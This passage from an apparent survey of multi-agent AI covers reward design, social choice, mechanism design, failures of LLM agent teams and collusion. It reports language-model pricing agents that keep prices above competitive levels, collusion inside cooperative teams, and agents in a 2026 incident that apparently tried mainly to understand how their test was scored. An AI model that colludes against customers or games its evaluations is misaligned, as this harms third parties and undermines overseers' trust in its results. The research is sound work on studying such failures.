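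A developer who ignores these questions still combines people's preferences by some rule. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that the standard method in effect uses the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. In comparisons with the other two answers, A wins 60 per cent of the time on average, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A. Without C, A would have come first.

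B may still be the better choice, for instance if the minority strongly dislikes A. But the ranking depends on which answers the developer happened to include, and pairwise choices alone don't show how strongly people feel.

Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems show what a developer gives up with each rule, so she can choose openly. This is useful, though some critics reply that the theorems leave social choice theory with little to offer, since no rule meets every reasonable condition. Another reply is that a developer can often avoid a collective choice by giving different users different answers. This works for things such as tone and length, but not for decisions that affect other people, such as whether the model should help someone write a fake review.

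Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied in 2025 how badly a training method can serve people on average. They divided the highest average payoff any model could achieve by the average payoff of the model the method produces. For the standard method, this ratio can be extremely large or even unbounded in the worst case, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

They found a much smaller worst-case ratio for a method called Nash learning from human feedback, and proved that no method can guarantee a smaller one. Nash learning treats training as a two-player zero-sum game in which two models compete to give the answer that people prefer. In the example above, it would choose A, with or without C. The developer gets a precise minimax goal, but she still has to decide whose preferences determine the winner. If she asks only the model's users, the preferences of the shop that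 receives the fake review won't be counted.

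## Can individual rewards be written to produce a wanted collective outcome?

Even if the principals have settled whose preferences count and know which outcome they want, a designer who trains agents can't choose that outcome directly. She writes a reward for each agent, the agents learn from these rewards and from each other, and the outcome depends on the behavior they end up learning.

### Working backwards from the outcome

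Game theorists usually start from the payoffs and look for the equilibria. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) describes the designer's task as the inverse problem, in which she knows the equilibrium she wants and looks for payoffs that lead to it. Write θ for the adjustable parts of the rewards, σ*(θ) for the equilibrium the agents reach under them, and L for the designer's loss, which measures how far an outcome falls short of what she wants. She then has to

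choose θ to minimise L(σ*(θ)).

Writing individual rewards that produce a wanted collective outcome can be easy when the game has a small payoff table. Suppose the principals in the three-plan game have agreed on Y. The designer could give each agent a bonus for choosing Y, adding 11 to the row agent's payoff and 6 to the column agent's. If the column agent chooses X, the row agent now gets 11 from Y and 10 from X. Y is also the row agent's best choice if the column agent chooses Y or Z, and it is the column agent's best choice whatever the row agent chooses.

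The designer can even limit the bonuses to cases where the other agent doesn't choose Y. Y is still each agent's best choice whatever the other does, and she pays nothing when both choose it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such promises in 2003. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) calls the problem trivial when the designer can set every payoff and wants one particular combination of actions.

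The problem gets harder when the designer can't set the payoffs freely. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) allows only rewards from a fixed list of values and requires the wanted outcome to be the only equilibrium. It also notes that an attacker who can alter the payoffs could use the same method to control the agents. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) studies a version called equilibrium design, in which the designer can change the incentives in an existing game but can't create a new one. Her rewards may depend on what has happened so far in the game.

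In most applications the wanted outcome is also a pattern of behaviour over thousands of steps, such as a lane of cars that keeps moving, which doesn't correspond to a single entry in a payoff table. The designer has to write a general reward formula, train the agents on it and see what they do. If the resulting game has several equilibria, the same formula can produce different behaviour in different training runs. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (2021) therefore first assumes a single equilibrium, and later adds a term to the agents' payoffs to handle games with more than one.

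*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) explains why a designer can't rely only on demonstrating the behaviour and letting a program work out the rewards behind it. If every payoff is zero, no agent can gain by changing its strategy, so every possible behaviour is an equilibrium and zero payoffs fit any demonstration. Less trivial answers are ambiguous too. Two agents who both choose Y may be playing the original three-plan game or one in which Y is always best. The difference matters when conditions change. For example, if one agent can no longer choose Y, the other should also switch plans in the first game but stay with Y in the second.

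Some added rewards are meant only to speed up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng and co-authors described a safe way to do this for a single agent. The designer gives every state s a number Ψ(s) for how promising it is, and adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run that never ends, the discounted additions cancel except for −Ψ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the best strategy doesn't change. With several agents, as Garrido-Merchán notes, such additions leave the set of equilibria unchanged but can affect which one the agents learn, so they can change the group's outcome.

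### What mechanism design can and can't offer

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s as mechanism design. They choose the rules of an auction, an election or a tax so that people who pursue their own interests produce a result the designer wants. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose you value a painting at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. Any bid above 7 wins the painting for 7, and any bid below 7 loses. If you value it at 5, bidding 8 wins it at a loss of 2. Your bid affects whether you win but not the price if you do, so you can't do better than to bid your true value.

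Garrido-Merchán treats a reward function as the counterpart of an auction's payment rule. An agent that collects high rewards without doing what the designer intended is like a bidder who profits from lying, because in both cases the rules fail to make the intended behaviour the most rewarding option.

He also works through a classic traffic example in which drivers choose between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. Everybody takes the second road because it is never slower than the first, so every trip takes an hour. If half of them used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. A toll on the second road worth x hours of a driver's time produces this split, because the travel time and toll then add up to 2x hours, which equals the first road's one hour when x is 1/2.

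The drivers gain nothing from the toll. Half of them still drive for an hour, and the other half drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes. The entire benefit goes to whoever receives the toll revenue.

Theory can also limit how much a designer could gain from better rewards. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of total travel time in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total, is 4/3 in this example. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it is never higher in road networks where each road's travel time rises linearly with traffic. Garrido-Merchán adds that the same limit holds for the average result of no-regret learners. Even a perfect toll can therefore save at most a quarter of total travel time in such networks.

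The parallel with mechanism design has limits. Mechanism designers take people's preferences as given and change the rules around them, while a reward designer writes what the agent will pursue. If she trains every agent for one principal, she doesn't have to persuade anybody to be honest. But if the agents belong to different principals, each principal may retrain their agent with a different reward. Mechanism designers also usually assume that participants will find the equilibrium, but learning programs often don't.

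### A weight on the other agent's payoff

One simple way to change rewards is to give each agent its own payoff plus w times the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma this gives an agent the following reward.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w is greater than 5, so w must be above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w is greater than 1 + w, so w must be above 1/4. Agents therefore always cooperate when w is above 2/3 and always defect when it is below 1/4. Between those values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other.

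At w = 1/2, for example, there are two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, with original payoffs of 0 and 5. This raises the total from 2 to 5, but the cooperating agent's principal gets 0, down from the 1 she received when both agents were selfish. In a third equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3, and the original payoffs average about 2.6 each. A designer who gradually raises w therefore passes through a range where the result depends on which equilibrium the agents learn.

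Each principal also has a reason to undo the change. If the column agent has a weight of 1 and always cooperates, the row principal gets 3 by using an agent with the same weight and 5 by using a selfish one. The method works when one designer controls both rewards, or when the principals can check that nobody has altered them.

In the three-plan game, the row agent prefers X at every weight w from 0 to 1. The column agent prefers Z when w is below 1/2, Y when w is between 1/2 and 2/3, and X when w is above 2/3. At w = 1, both agents receive the sum of the payoffs, so the game becomes a team game in which X is best for both.

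A designer who sets w to 1 has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to maximize the sum of the payoffs. This favors the match the column principal likes least, even though the change looks like a way to make the agents considerate. As before, tripling her payoffs would make Z the best match instead. The change also doesn't ensure that the agents meet. A mismatch still gives both agents zero, so all three matches remain equilibria, and two separately trained agents could still settle on different plans.

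### Guilt, envy and social value orientation

People in experiments often give up money to avoid unequal results. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt described this in 1999 with a formula that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted for reinforcement learning. With N agents and payoffs r, agent i maximises

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

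where the sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α determines how much an agent minds having less than others, which we can loosely call envy, and β how much it minds having more, or guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator now gets 5 − 5β, so it prefers to cooperate if β is above 2/5. But an agent that faces a defector still does better by defecting, whatever the weights are, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Guilt only adds mutual cooperation as a second equilibrium, while a prosocial weight above 2/3 removes the mutual defection equilibrium.

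In the three-plan game, the row agent values X at 10 − 8β, Y at 7 − 3β and Z at 5. If the guilt weight β is above 2/3, both agents prefer Z, whereas a prosocial weight of 1 leads both to prefer X. A designer could describe either change as making the agents care about each other, but the principals would get 5 each from Z, and 10 and 2 from X.

Hughes and colleagues tested the formula on groups of five agents in two video games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, somebody has to clear away waste before apples can grow. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have picked bare. Agents could fine each other in both games. Because rewards arrive at different times, each agent compared running totals that gave less and less weight to rewards as they aged. Ordinary learners failed to reach good collective results in either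 game.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where it raised the group's return without requiring fines, provided that enough agents had it. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped a little, but envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it. An envious agent fines those who pick too fast, so they lose reward immediately, long before the patch runs out. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. Their results show that these rewards can make learners cooperate, but also that the designer has to know what kind of dilemma she faces to pick the right one.

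Psychologists describe such attitudes more generally by a person's social value orientation, an angle for how she weighs her own results against those of others. At 0 degrees she cares only about herself, and at 45 degrees she cares equally about both. In its simplest form, the angle's tangent is the prosocial weight w, and agents in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate above about 34 degrees. In 2020, Kevin McKee and co-authors used a different form, which penalized each agent when the actual ratio between its own and others' rewards differed from the ratio set by its target angle. They found that agents trained in groups with mixed orientations tended to learn better and more general strategies than those trained in uniform groups.

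The choice between the two forms affects the outcome. At 45 degrees, the simple form makes both agents in the three-plan game favour X, because it adds up the payoffs. The form based on ratios makes them favour Z if the penalty is large enough, because only Z gives them equal payoffs.

### Sharing rewards and signing contracts

Agents can also exchange part of what they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

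Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ.

With two agents, this has the same effect on behaviour as a prosocial weight of w = (1 − s)/s. Cooperation in our prisoner's dilemma requires a w above 2/3, so each agent can keep just under 60 per cent. The largest share each agent can keep while everyone still cooperates is the game's self-interest level, and a low level means severe conflict between individual and group interests. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) found a level of 3/4 for a prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs. It also allowed transfers to differ between pairs of agents, which in some games lets every agent keep more.

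To estimate the level in more complex games, Willis and colleagues first trained agents to be selfish and then lowered s step by step. They started from selfish behaviour so that any later cooperation would be good evidence that the new rewards had caused it. Five training runs in a game with seven agents gave these results.

| Share each agent keeps | Average total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
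| 46% | 208 | 231 |
| 33% | 295 | 171 |
| 29% | 540 | 45 |
| 25% | 510 | 48 |
| 22% | 524 | 30 |

Results improved sharply when the share of its own reward that each agent kept fell from 33 to 29 per cent. At 29 per cent, an agent's own reward counts about two and a half times as much to it as any one other agent's. Going further towards a full team reward, at which each agent would keep a seventh, brought no clear benefit, so agents didn't have to become fully selfless. The threshold depends on the learning method as well as the game, since a better learner might cooperate at a higher share, and there were only five runs.

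A contract can make payments depend on what the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two agents might agree that a lone defector pays the other agent 3. The defector then ends up with 2 and the cooperator with 3, so cooperation is best whatever the other agent does. Both have reason to sign, because each gets 3 instead of 1, and neither has to pay since both cooperate. Phillip Christoffersen and co-authors introduced such contracts for reinforcement learners in 2022. Willis and colleagues object that agents would have to specify payments for every combination of actions in every state, while agents using reward exchange need to agree on only one number in advance.

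In the three-plan game, the row agent could offer the column agent 4 for meeting on X. Each would then have 6, which is more than either gets on Z. But any payment between 0 and 10 leaves both better off than a mismatch, so the agents now have to bargain over the payment. Payments also work only if payoffs can be transferred and are measured in the same unit.

Whether such payments make an outcome fair depends on what the reward stands for. In Cleanup, the agents who pick apples may give part of their reward to those who clean. Kim and Sycara still consider this unfair. They leave gifts out when they measure fairness, and the cleaners receive hardly any reward from the task itself. This seems too strict if the reward is money that reaches the cleaners' principals, since the cleaners have then been paid. But if the gift is only a number that the training program adds, the cleaners' principals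 end up with no apples, and Kim and Sycara are right to ignore it.

### A planner that learns to tax

In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and co-authors published in its final form in 2022, simulated workers learn how to earn an income while a planner learns what taxes to charge them. Garrido-Merchán classes it as a game in which the planner moves first and the workers respond. The planner's reward is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total income, and equality is

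1 − G × N/(N − 1),

where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all incomes are the same and 0 if one worker has everything.

One compromise is to multiply total income by equality, but with two workers the result depends only on the lower income. If their incomes are a and b, with b the smaller, equality is 2b/(a + b), and multiplying it by the total, a + b, gives 2b. In the three-plan game, the objective is 4 for X, 8 for Y and 10 for Z, the same ranking as the maximin function.

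With more workers, the product is a weighted sum of incomes, and the weights depend on income rank. For four workers, the weights from richest to poorest are 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2. If the richest worker earns an extra coin and nobody else's income changes, the planner's reward stays the same. Some people would endorse these weights, but few would guess them from the phrase "equality times productivity".

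### Racing etiquette as a reward

Gran Turismo Sophy is a program that beat some of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Finishing first is easy to score, but racing also has rules of sportsmanship, and stewards have to judge who was to blame for a collision. Peter Wurman and co-authors, who described the program in 2022, had to express these rules in numbers. They rewarded progress along the track and overtaking, and subtracted points for leaving the track. Because a program can't reliably assign blame, they also penalised every collision the car was involved in, with extra penalties for those a steward would probably condemn, such as hitting another car from behind.

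The size of these penalties determines how the car treats others. If they are too small, it will push rivals aside when that gains enough time, but if they are too large, it will give way to anyone who drives at it, which other drivers can exploit. A self-driving car that has to merge into a full lane needs a similar balance, but its designer has no race result to check whether the balance is right.

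### Keeping several objectives apart

A designer can give each agent separate payoffs for objectives such as cost and time, instead of combining them into one number. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), two commuters each choose between a taxi and a train. The train costs 5 and takes 30. The taxi costs 20, or 10 each if they share it, and takes 10.

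Suppose each commuter values a unit of time at v units of money. If the other commuter takes the taxi, the taxi costs 10 + 10v in total and the train costs 5 + 30v, so the taxi is better when v is above 1/4. If the other commuter takes the train, the taxi is better only when v is above 3/4. When v is between 1/4 and 3/4, each commuter wants to do what the other does. So how much the commuters value time affects which game they are playing.

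It also matters whether outcomes are weighed one at a time or after averaging. Suppose a commuter alternates between a shared taxi and the train, and is late whenever a trip takes more than 25 minutes. Her average travel time is 20 minutes, so she is on time if we judge the average, but late every other day if we judge each trip. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish these two criteria and note that researchers had paid little attention to the difference in settings with several agents.

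*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) studies Pareto–Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no agent can improve one of its objectives on its own without making another worse. A designer can look for these equilibria without choosing weights for the objectives, but this may not rule out any outcomes. In the commuting game, all four combinations of taxi and train qualify, because switching either saves money and takes longer or saves time and costs more.

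Lin and colleagues prove that every Pareto–Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for some choice of positive weights, and that every Nash equilibrium under positive weights is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. Using lists of payoffs therefore postpones the choice of weights but doesn't remove it. This can be useful when the weights aren't known yet. Lin and colleagues describe a method that explores the environment without weights and can then compute an equilibrium for whatever weights people choose later, although it assumes a program that can solve for Nash equilibria exactly. The weights combine only a single agent's objectives, so how much one agent's results should count against another's has to be decided separately.

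### Goals that an agent either meets or misses

Another option is to specify what should happen and how often. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) expresses each agent's goal in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One goal might be to "eventually collect an apple and never get hit" with a probability of at least 0.8. A program turns the statement into a small automaton, which tracks whether the agent has collected an apple or been hit. At the end of the episode, the agent receives 1 if the statement was true and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the probability that the statement is true.

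The designer therefore no longer has to guess how many points an apple is worth compared with a hit, which is a common source of error. The table shows results from four of the eight test tasks, each for the agent that did best. The last column adds up how much the agents could raise their chances of success when the researchers retrained them one at a time, a total that would be 0 at a perfect equilibrium.

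| Goal | Required | Achieved | 95% interval | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hunting the stag together | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Take a coin of one's own colour first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.04 |
| Claim territory before the other agent | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.03 |
| Collect an apple and never get hit | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the achieved probability is above the required probability, but the interval includes values below the required one, so the test is inconclusive. The agents are also far from an equilibrium. Adalat and colleagues stress that an equilibrium doesn't ensure that anyone meets the required probability. Their method looks for an equilibrium that is good enough for one chosen agent, even if others fail.

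The algorithm may also have to choose between agents' interests. One of the paper's learning methods must pick an equilibrium whenever a stage of the game has several. It picks the one with the highest total reward and breaks ties by the highest minimum reward. In the three-plan game, this rule would choose X. The rule acts as a welfare function even though the designer has not written one into the agents' goals.

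Thresholds can help agents cooperate, however. *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals* (Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi, 2023) gives an example in which the first agent can take a small reward at once or hand control to the second. The second agent can then collect a reward of 1 at every step until it chooses to stop, which releases a large reward to the first. Later rewards are worth less. Suppose they halve with each step, the small reward is 5 and the large one is 320. If the second agent never stopped, it would collect 1 in total. After four steps it has about 0.94. If that meets its threshold, it can stop, and the first agent then receives 320/32 = 10.

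If the second agent maximises its reward, it never stops, because there is always a little more to collect. The first agent foresees this and takes 5, so the second gets nothing. If the second agent's goal is only to reach 0.9, it can stop after four steps, and both do better. It gains nothing by stopping, so it may still continue, but there is now an equilibrium in which it stops.

In the three-plan game, Y is the only match that satisfies both agents when the row agent's threshold is 7 and the column agent's is 4. If the column agent's threshold is 5, no match satisfies both. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore decides the compromise between the principals. Rajasekaran and colleagues also let agents have several thresholds and try to meet as many as possible, which restores some of the detail lost with a single threshold.

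### Rewards written by language models

Writing any of these rewards takes skill and many attempts. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that doing it by hand is "becoming obsolete" for multi-agent systems. A person would describe the goal in ordinary language, and a language model would write the reward function and revise it based on what the agents learn. The researchers expect goals described this way to carry over to new settings, match what people want more closely and be easier for people to check.

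Their main evidence is Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots. Its rewards did better than those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. A similar system, Text2Reward, succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time on new movement tasks. A third, CARD, lets a language model judge the resulting behaviour and improve the reward without human help. These results are impressive, and models newer than GPT-4 can probably write better code.

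But the results come mainly from single agents, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Eureka also had a human-written measure of success for each task, such as whether a robot hand turned the cube, that it could use to compare candidate rewards. This shows that a language model can find a reward that serves a known criterion, which would help with credit assignment in a team, but not that it can supply a criterion when the principals disagree.

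In the three-plan game, a language model could reasonably turn the instruction "work together efficiently and fairly" into the sum of the payoffs, their product or the smaller of the two, and the agents would then favour X, Y or Z respectively. Su and colleagues list ambiguity as a problem and say that different models, or the same model with different prompts, may write very different rewards for "agents should cooperate". A plain-language instruction is easier to read than code, but people who would object to different rewards could all approve the same instruction. They would have to look at the reward function or its results to find out what they had agreed to.

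Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their claims but have not run them. One would compare rewards written by language models with those written by experts, including in games where agents compete for resources. It would measure task success, coordination, the amount of training needed and the time spent on design, but not how the benefits are divided among the agents. In another, the designer would announce halfway through training that "safety is now paramount", and the language model would have to adjust the reward. The researchers would score the result against a target of 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. The announcement does not specify these weights, and another reader might have given safety a weight of 0.99.

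## How are teams of language-model agents told what to achieve, and how does this fail?

People who set up a team of language models usually take models that somebody else has trained and describe the goal in words instead of writing a reward function. As a result, the team has no numerical score for how well it is doing.

An agent in such a team is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, and keeps working until it determines that its task is finished. Its instructions are in its prompt, the text it receives before it starts. When all the agents work for the same user, they are in a common-interest game with one designer, where the goal should be easiest to state.

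### One request on its way through a team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan so that it isn't lost if the agent's text exceeds 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the system cuts off the excess. The lead agent then creates subagents, gives each a task and waits while they search in parallel. Once they report back, it combines their findings and decides whether to do more research. When it has enough, another agent adds the citations.

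Suppose a head teacher asks a team like this to find laptops that will last 200 pupils four years, for at most £60,000. The lead agent has one subagent look for laptops and another look for repair cover.

| Step | What happens | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The head teacher types one sentence | The school's software runs only on Windows |
| Splitting | The lead agent asks for laptops and repair cover, each within £60,000 | The laptops have to last four years |
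| Subagents' work | One finds laptops at £280 each, the other finds cover at £40 each | The budget covers both, and £56,000 plus £8,000 is £64,000 |
| Reporting back | The first subagent sends a short summary | The price is valid only until Friday |
| Checking | A checking agent confirms that the report has a price, a supplier and sources | Nobody has asked whether the laptops suit the school |

The head teacher caused only the first of these problems. After that, models write instructions and summaries for other models, and she may never see them, so a mistake can enter the goal after she has stated it correctly.

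Both subagents stayed within the limit they were given, but the team went over budget. *Global Coherence* (2026) studies failures like this, in which the team goes wrong even though every agent is right. They occur when the team needs information that no part of the system keeps track of, such as how much money is left. In the paper's experiments, the tested changes to how the models ran didn't remove these failures, but making part of the system responsible for the missing information did.

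### What developers tell subagents

At first, Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

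Teaching slides from UT Austin give an example of such an instruction. The subagent has to find out why a schedule file is out of date and return the cause, the line of code that proves it and one minimal fix, without editing any files. It must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

Users rarely specify how much effort an answer is worth. Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system created 50 subagents for simple questions and kept searching for sources that didn't exist. The developers added rules of thumb to the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. These rules also affect how much an answer costs, because Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

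Developers also have to decide what a subagent should report. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a customer's full order history and passes on only 50 to 100 tokens. The guide recommends using a separate subagent in this way when the subtask is well defined and the criteria for what to extract are clear. The lead agent can't give the subagent such criteria if it doesn't yet know which details will matter.

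Research reports rarely have a single right answer that a program could check, so Anthropic used a language model to grade them for factual accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and efficient use of tools. Human testers still caught problems that the automatic tests missed, such as that early agents often chose websites designed to rank high in search results over more authoritative sources such as academic papers.

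A check can also become the goal. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored.

Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent did 90.2 per cent better than the same model alone on an internal research test. The team may have done better because it did more work, so the result doesn't show that the lead agent divided the goal well. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. *ToMAS* (2026) cites several comparisons in which simpler systems generally beat teams when both had the same budget.

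### Counting the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often different failures occur. They collected 1,642 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven systems. One of the systems was ChatDev, in which language models play the staff of a software company.

The researchers studied 150 traces by hand and derived 14 types of failure from them. Human annotators agreed well on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then checked a language model against human annotators and used it to label the remaining traces.

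Cemri and colleagues attributed 44.2 per cent of the failures to system design, a category that consists of five types. Roughly 32 per cent were misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent had written, and 24 per cent were problems with checking the work or stopping too early.

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
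| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Losing track of the conversation | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |

These shares aren't fixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, still quotes an earlier breakdown that attributes about 42 per cent of failures to specification and design and 37 per cent to misalignment between agents. The seven systems also ran on older models, so current teams may fail less often or in different ways.

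### Did the goal go unstated, or did the agents not follow it?

Over 40 per cent of failures are classed as specification problems, but badly written goals may explain only some of them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes the category as covering problems such as ambiguous roles and missing rules for when to stop. The category also includes agents disobeying a specification they were given, which accounts for 13.3 per cent of all failures. Another 18.5 per cent are repeated steps and lost conversations, which can happen however well the goal is stated.

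Not recognising when to stop is more ambiguous, because the agent may have ignored a stopping rule or never received one. The misalignment category also includes failing to ask for clarification, which accounts for 6.8 per cent of failures. Together, these two types make up about 19 per cent of failures and seem the most likely to result from an unstated goal. That figure is only a rough estimate of how often unstated goals cause failures, because the labels describe what went wrong in a trace, not what caused it. For example, a vague request might also lead an agent to repeat its steps.

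In one example of agents failing to follow a request, researchers asked ChatDev for the word game Wordle with a new five-letter word each day, and it wrote a game with a fixed list of words. It used a fixed list again even after they explicitly asked for a game without one.

The researchers also tried two ways of improving ChatDev on a set of programming tasks. Better role instructions raised its success rate from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. A new workflow, which let agents send work back until a senior agent approved it, raised the rate to 40.6 per cent. These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 successes on 32 tasks, which would mean the two changes differed by only two tasks. Clearer instructions seem to help, but ChatDev still failed most of the tasks with either change.

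Sometimes a model can't carry out an instruction even though it is clear. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, which first asks a language model to list a fixed number of agents in a required format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, formatting mistakes caused 53 per cent of the errors on one test of knowledge and reasoning and 57 per cent on a mathematics test. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes even if the stated goal stayed the same.

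More recent work also finds many failures that better-written goals wouldn't prevent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted failures in runs that ended in a wrong answer, and a run could have several. Agents mishandled evidence or the output of their tools in 1,430 runs. In 300 of these, they ignored a relevant result or didn't share it with the agents who needed it, and in 14 they misread a result. In 1,390 runs, an agent misunderstood the task or reasoned badly about it. Because this last group combines both problems, its size doesn't show how often the task was unclear.

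*ToMAS* reports that detailed roles and standard procedures reduce design failures, but misalignment between agents remains, which it defines as failing to track, interpret or respond to what other agents know, intend or are responsible for. Even if a subagent is prompted to share important findings, it still has to work out which ones matter to the other agents.

To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would have to rerun the same task with only the instructions changed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents with private information, uses some paired comparisons within the same scenario. These are better evidence of causes than labels on separate runs.

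### Clear instructions from different principals

In a market, each agent has its own principal, and agents that follow clear instructions well can still produce a result that is bad for others. In a 2024 study of simulated markets, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. They instructed each model to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The models could see past prices but couldn't talk to each other. They soon charged more than firms would in ordinary competition. When the instructions also included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

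A small example shows why a profit-maximising agent might do this. Two shops buy a product for £4, and ten customers a day will each pay up to £10 for one. Customers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Price at both shops | Daily profit of each shop | Customers' total saving |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | £5 | £50 |
| £9 | £25 | £10 |

The saving is what the customers would have paid minus what they did pay. If one shop cuts its price from £9 to £8, it gets all ten customers and earns £40 that day. But if the other shop responds by charging £5 from then on, both will soon earn £5 a day. Over a month, an agent that expects this response earns more by staying at £9.

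Both agents have then done what their principals asked. The shops' combined extra earnings of £40 a day come entirely from the customers, who aren't principals. Somebody has to add a limit on the customers' behalf, such as a ban on coordinating prices, and then work out how to recognise coordination between agents that never exchange a message.

Letting agents message each other can make the problem worse. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and co-authors simulated auctions in which several buyers and sellers make offers at the same time. Sellers were more likely to collude when they could talk to each other, although the likelihood of collusion also depended on the model.

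In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from 2025, assistants shop for customers while other agents represent businesses. The assistants strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality. The assistants didn't follow their goal well, since a customer who wants the best deal needs an assistant that compares offers. If all assistants behave like this, businesses have more reason to invest in speed than in quality.

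### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and others, sorts such failures into three categories. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when the two laptop subagents overspend. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when each agent in the three-plan game holds out for its own favourite plan. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as the two shops do.

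Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, while collusion is unwanted cooperation. Training agents to cooperate better may therefore reduce the first two but make collusion more likely.

### Collusion inside a cooperative team

Agents in a team with one stated goal might also collude. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested this with three kinds of task: dividing up software work, scheduling meetings, and managing patients and supplies in hospitals. Each task has a joint score F that all the agents should maximise. If x* is the team's result in normal operation and x̃ the result when some agents coordinate among themselves, the researchers call those agents collusive when

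F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a threshold above zero.

Ordinary mistakes can also lower the joint score, so the researchers used two further measures. The first is the coalition's advantage. They calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action, then subtracted the coalition's average from everybody else's. If the coalition's members could each have gained 1 and the others 3, the advantage is 2. For the second measure, a language model read the agents' messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

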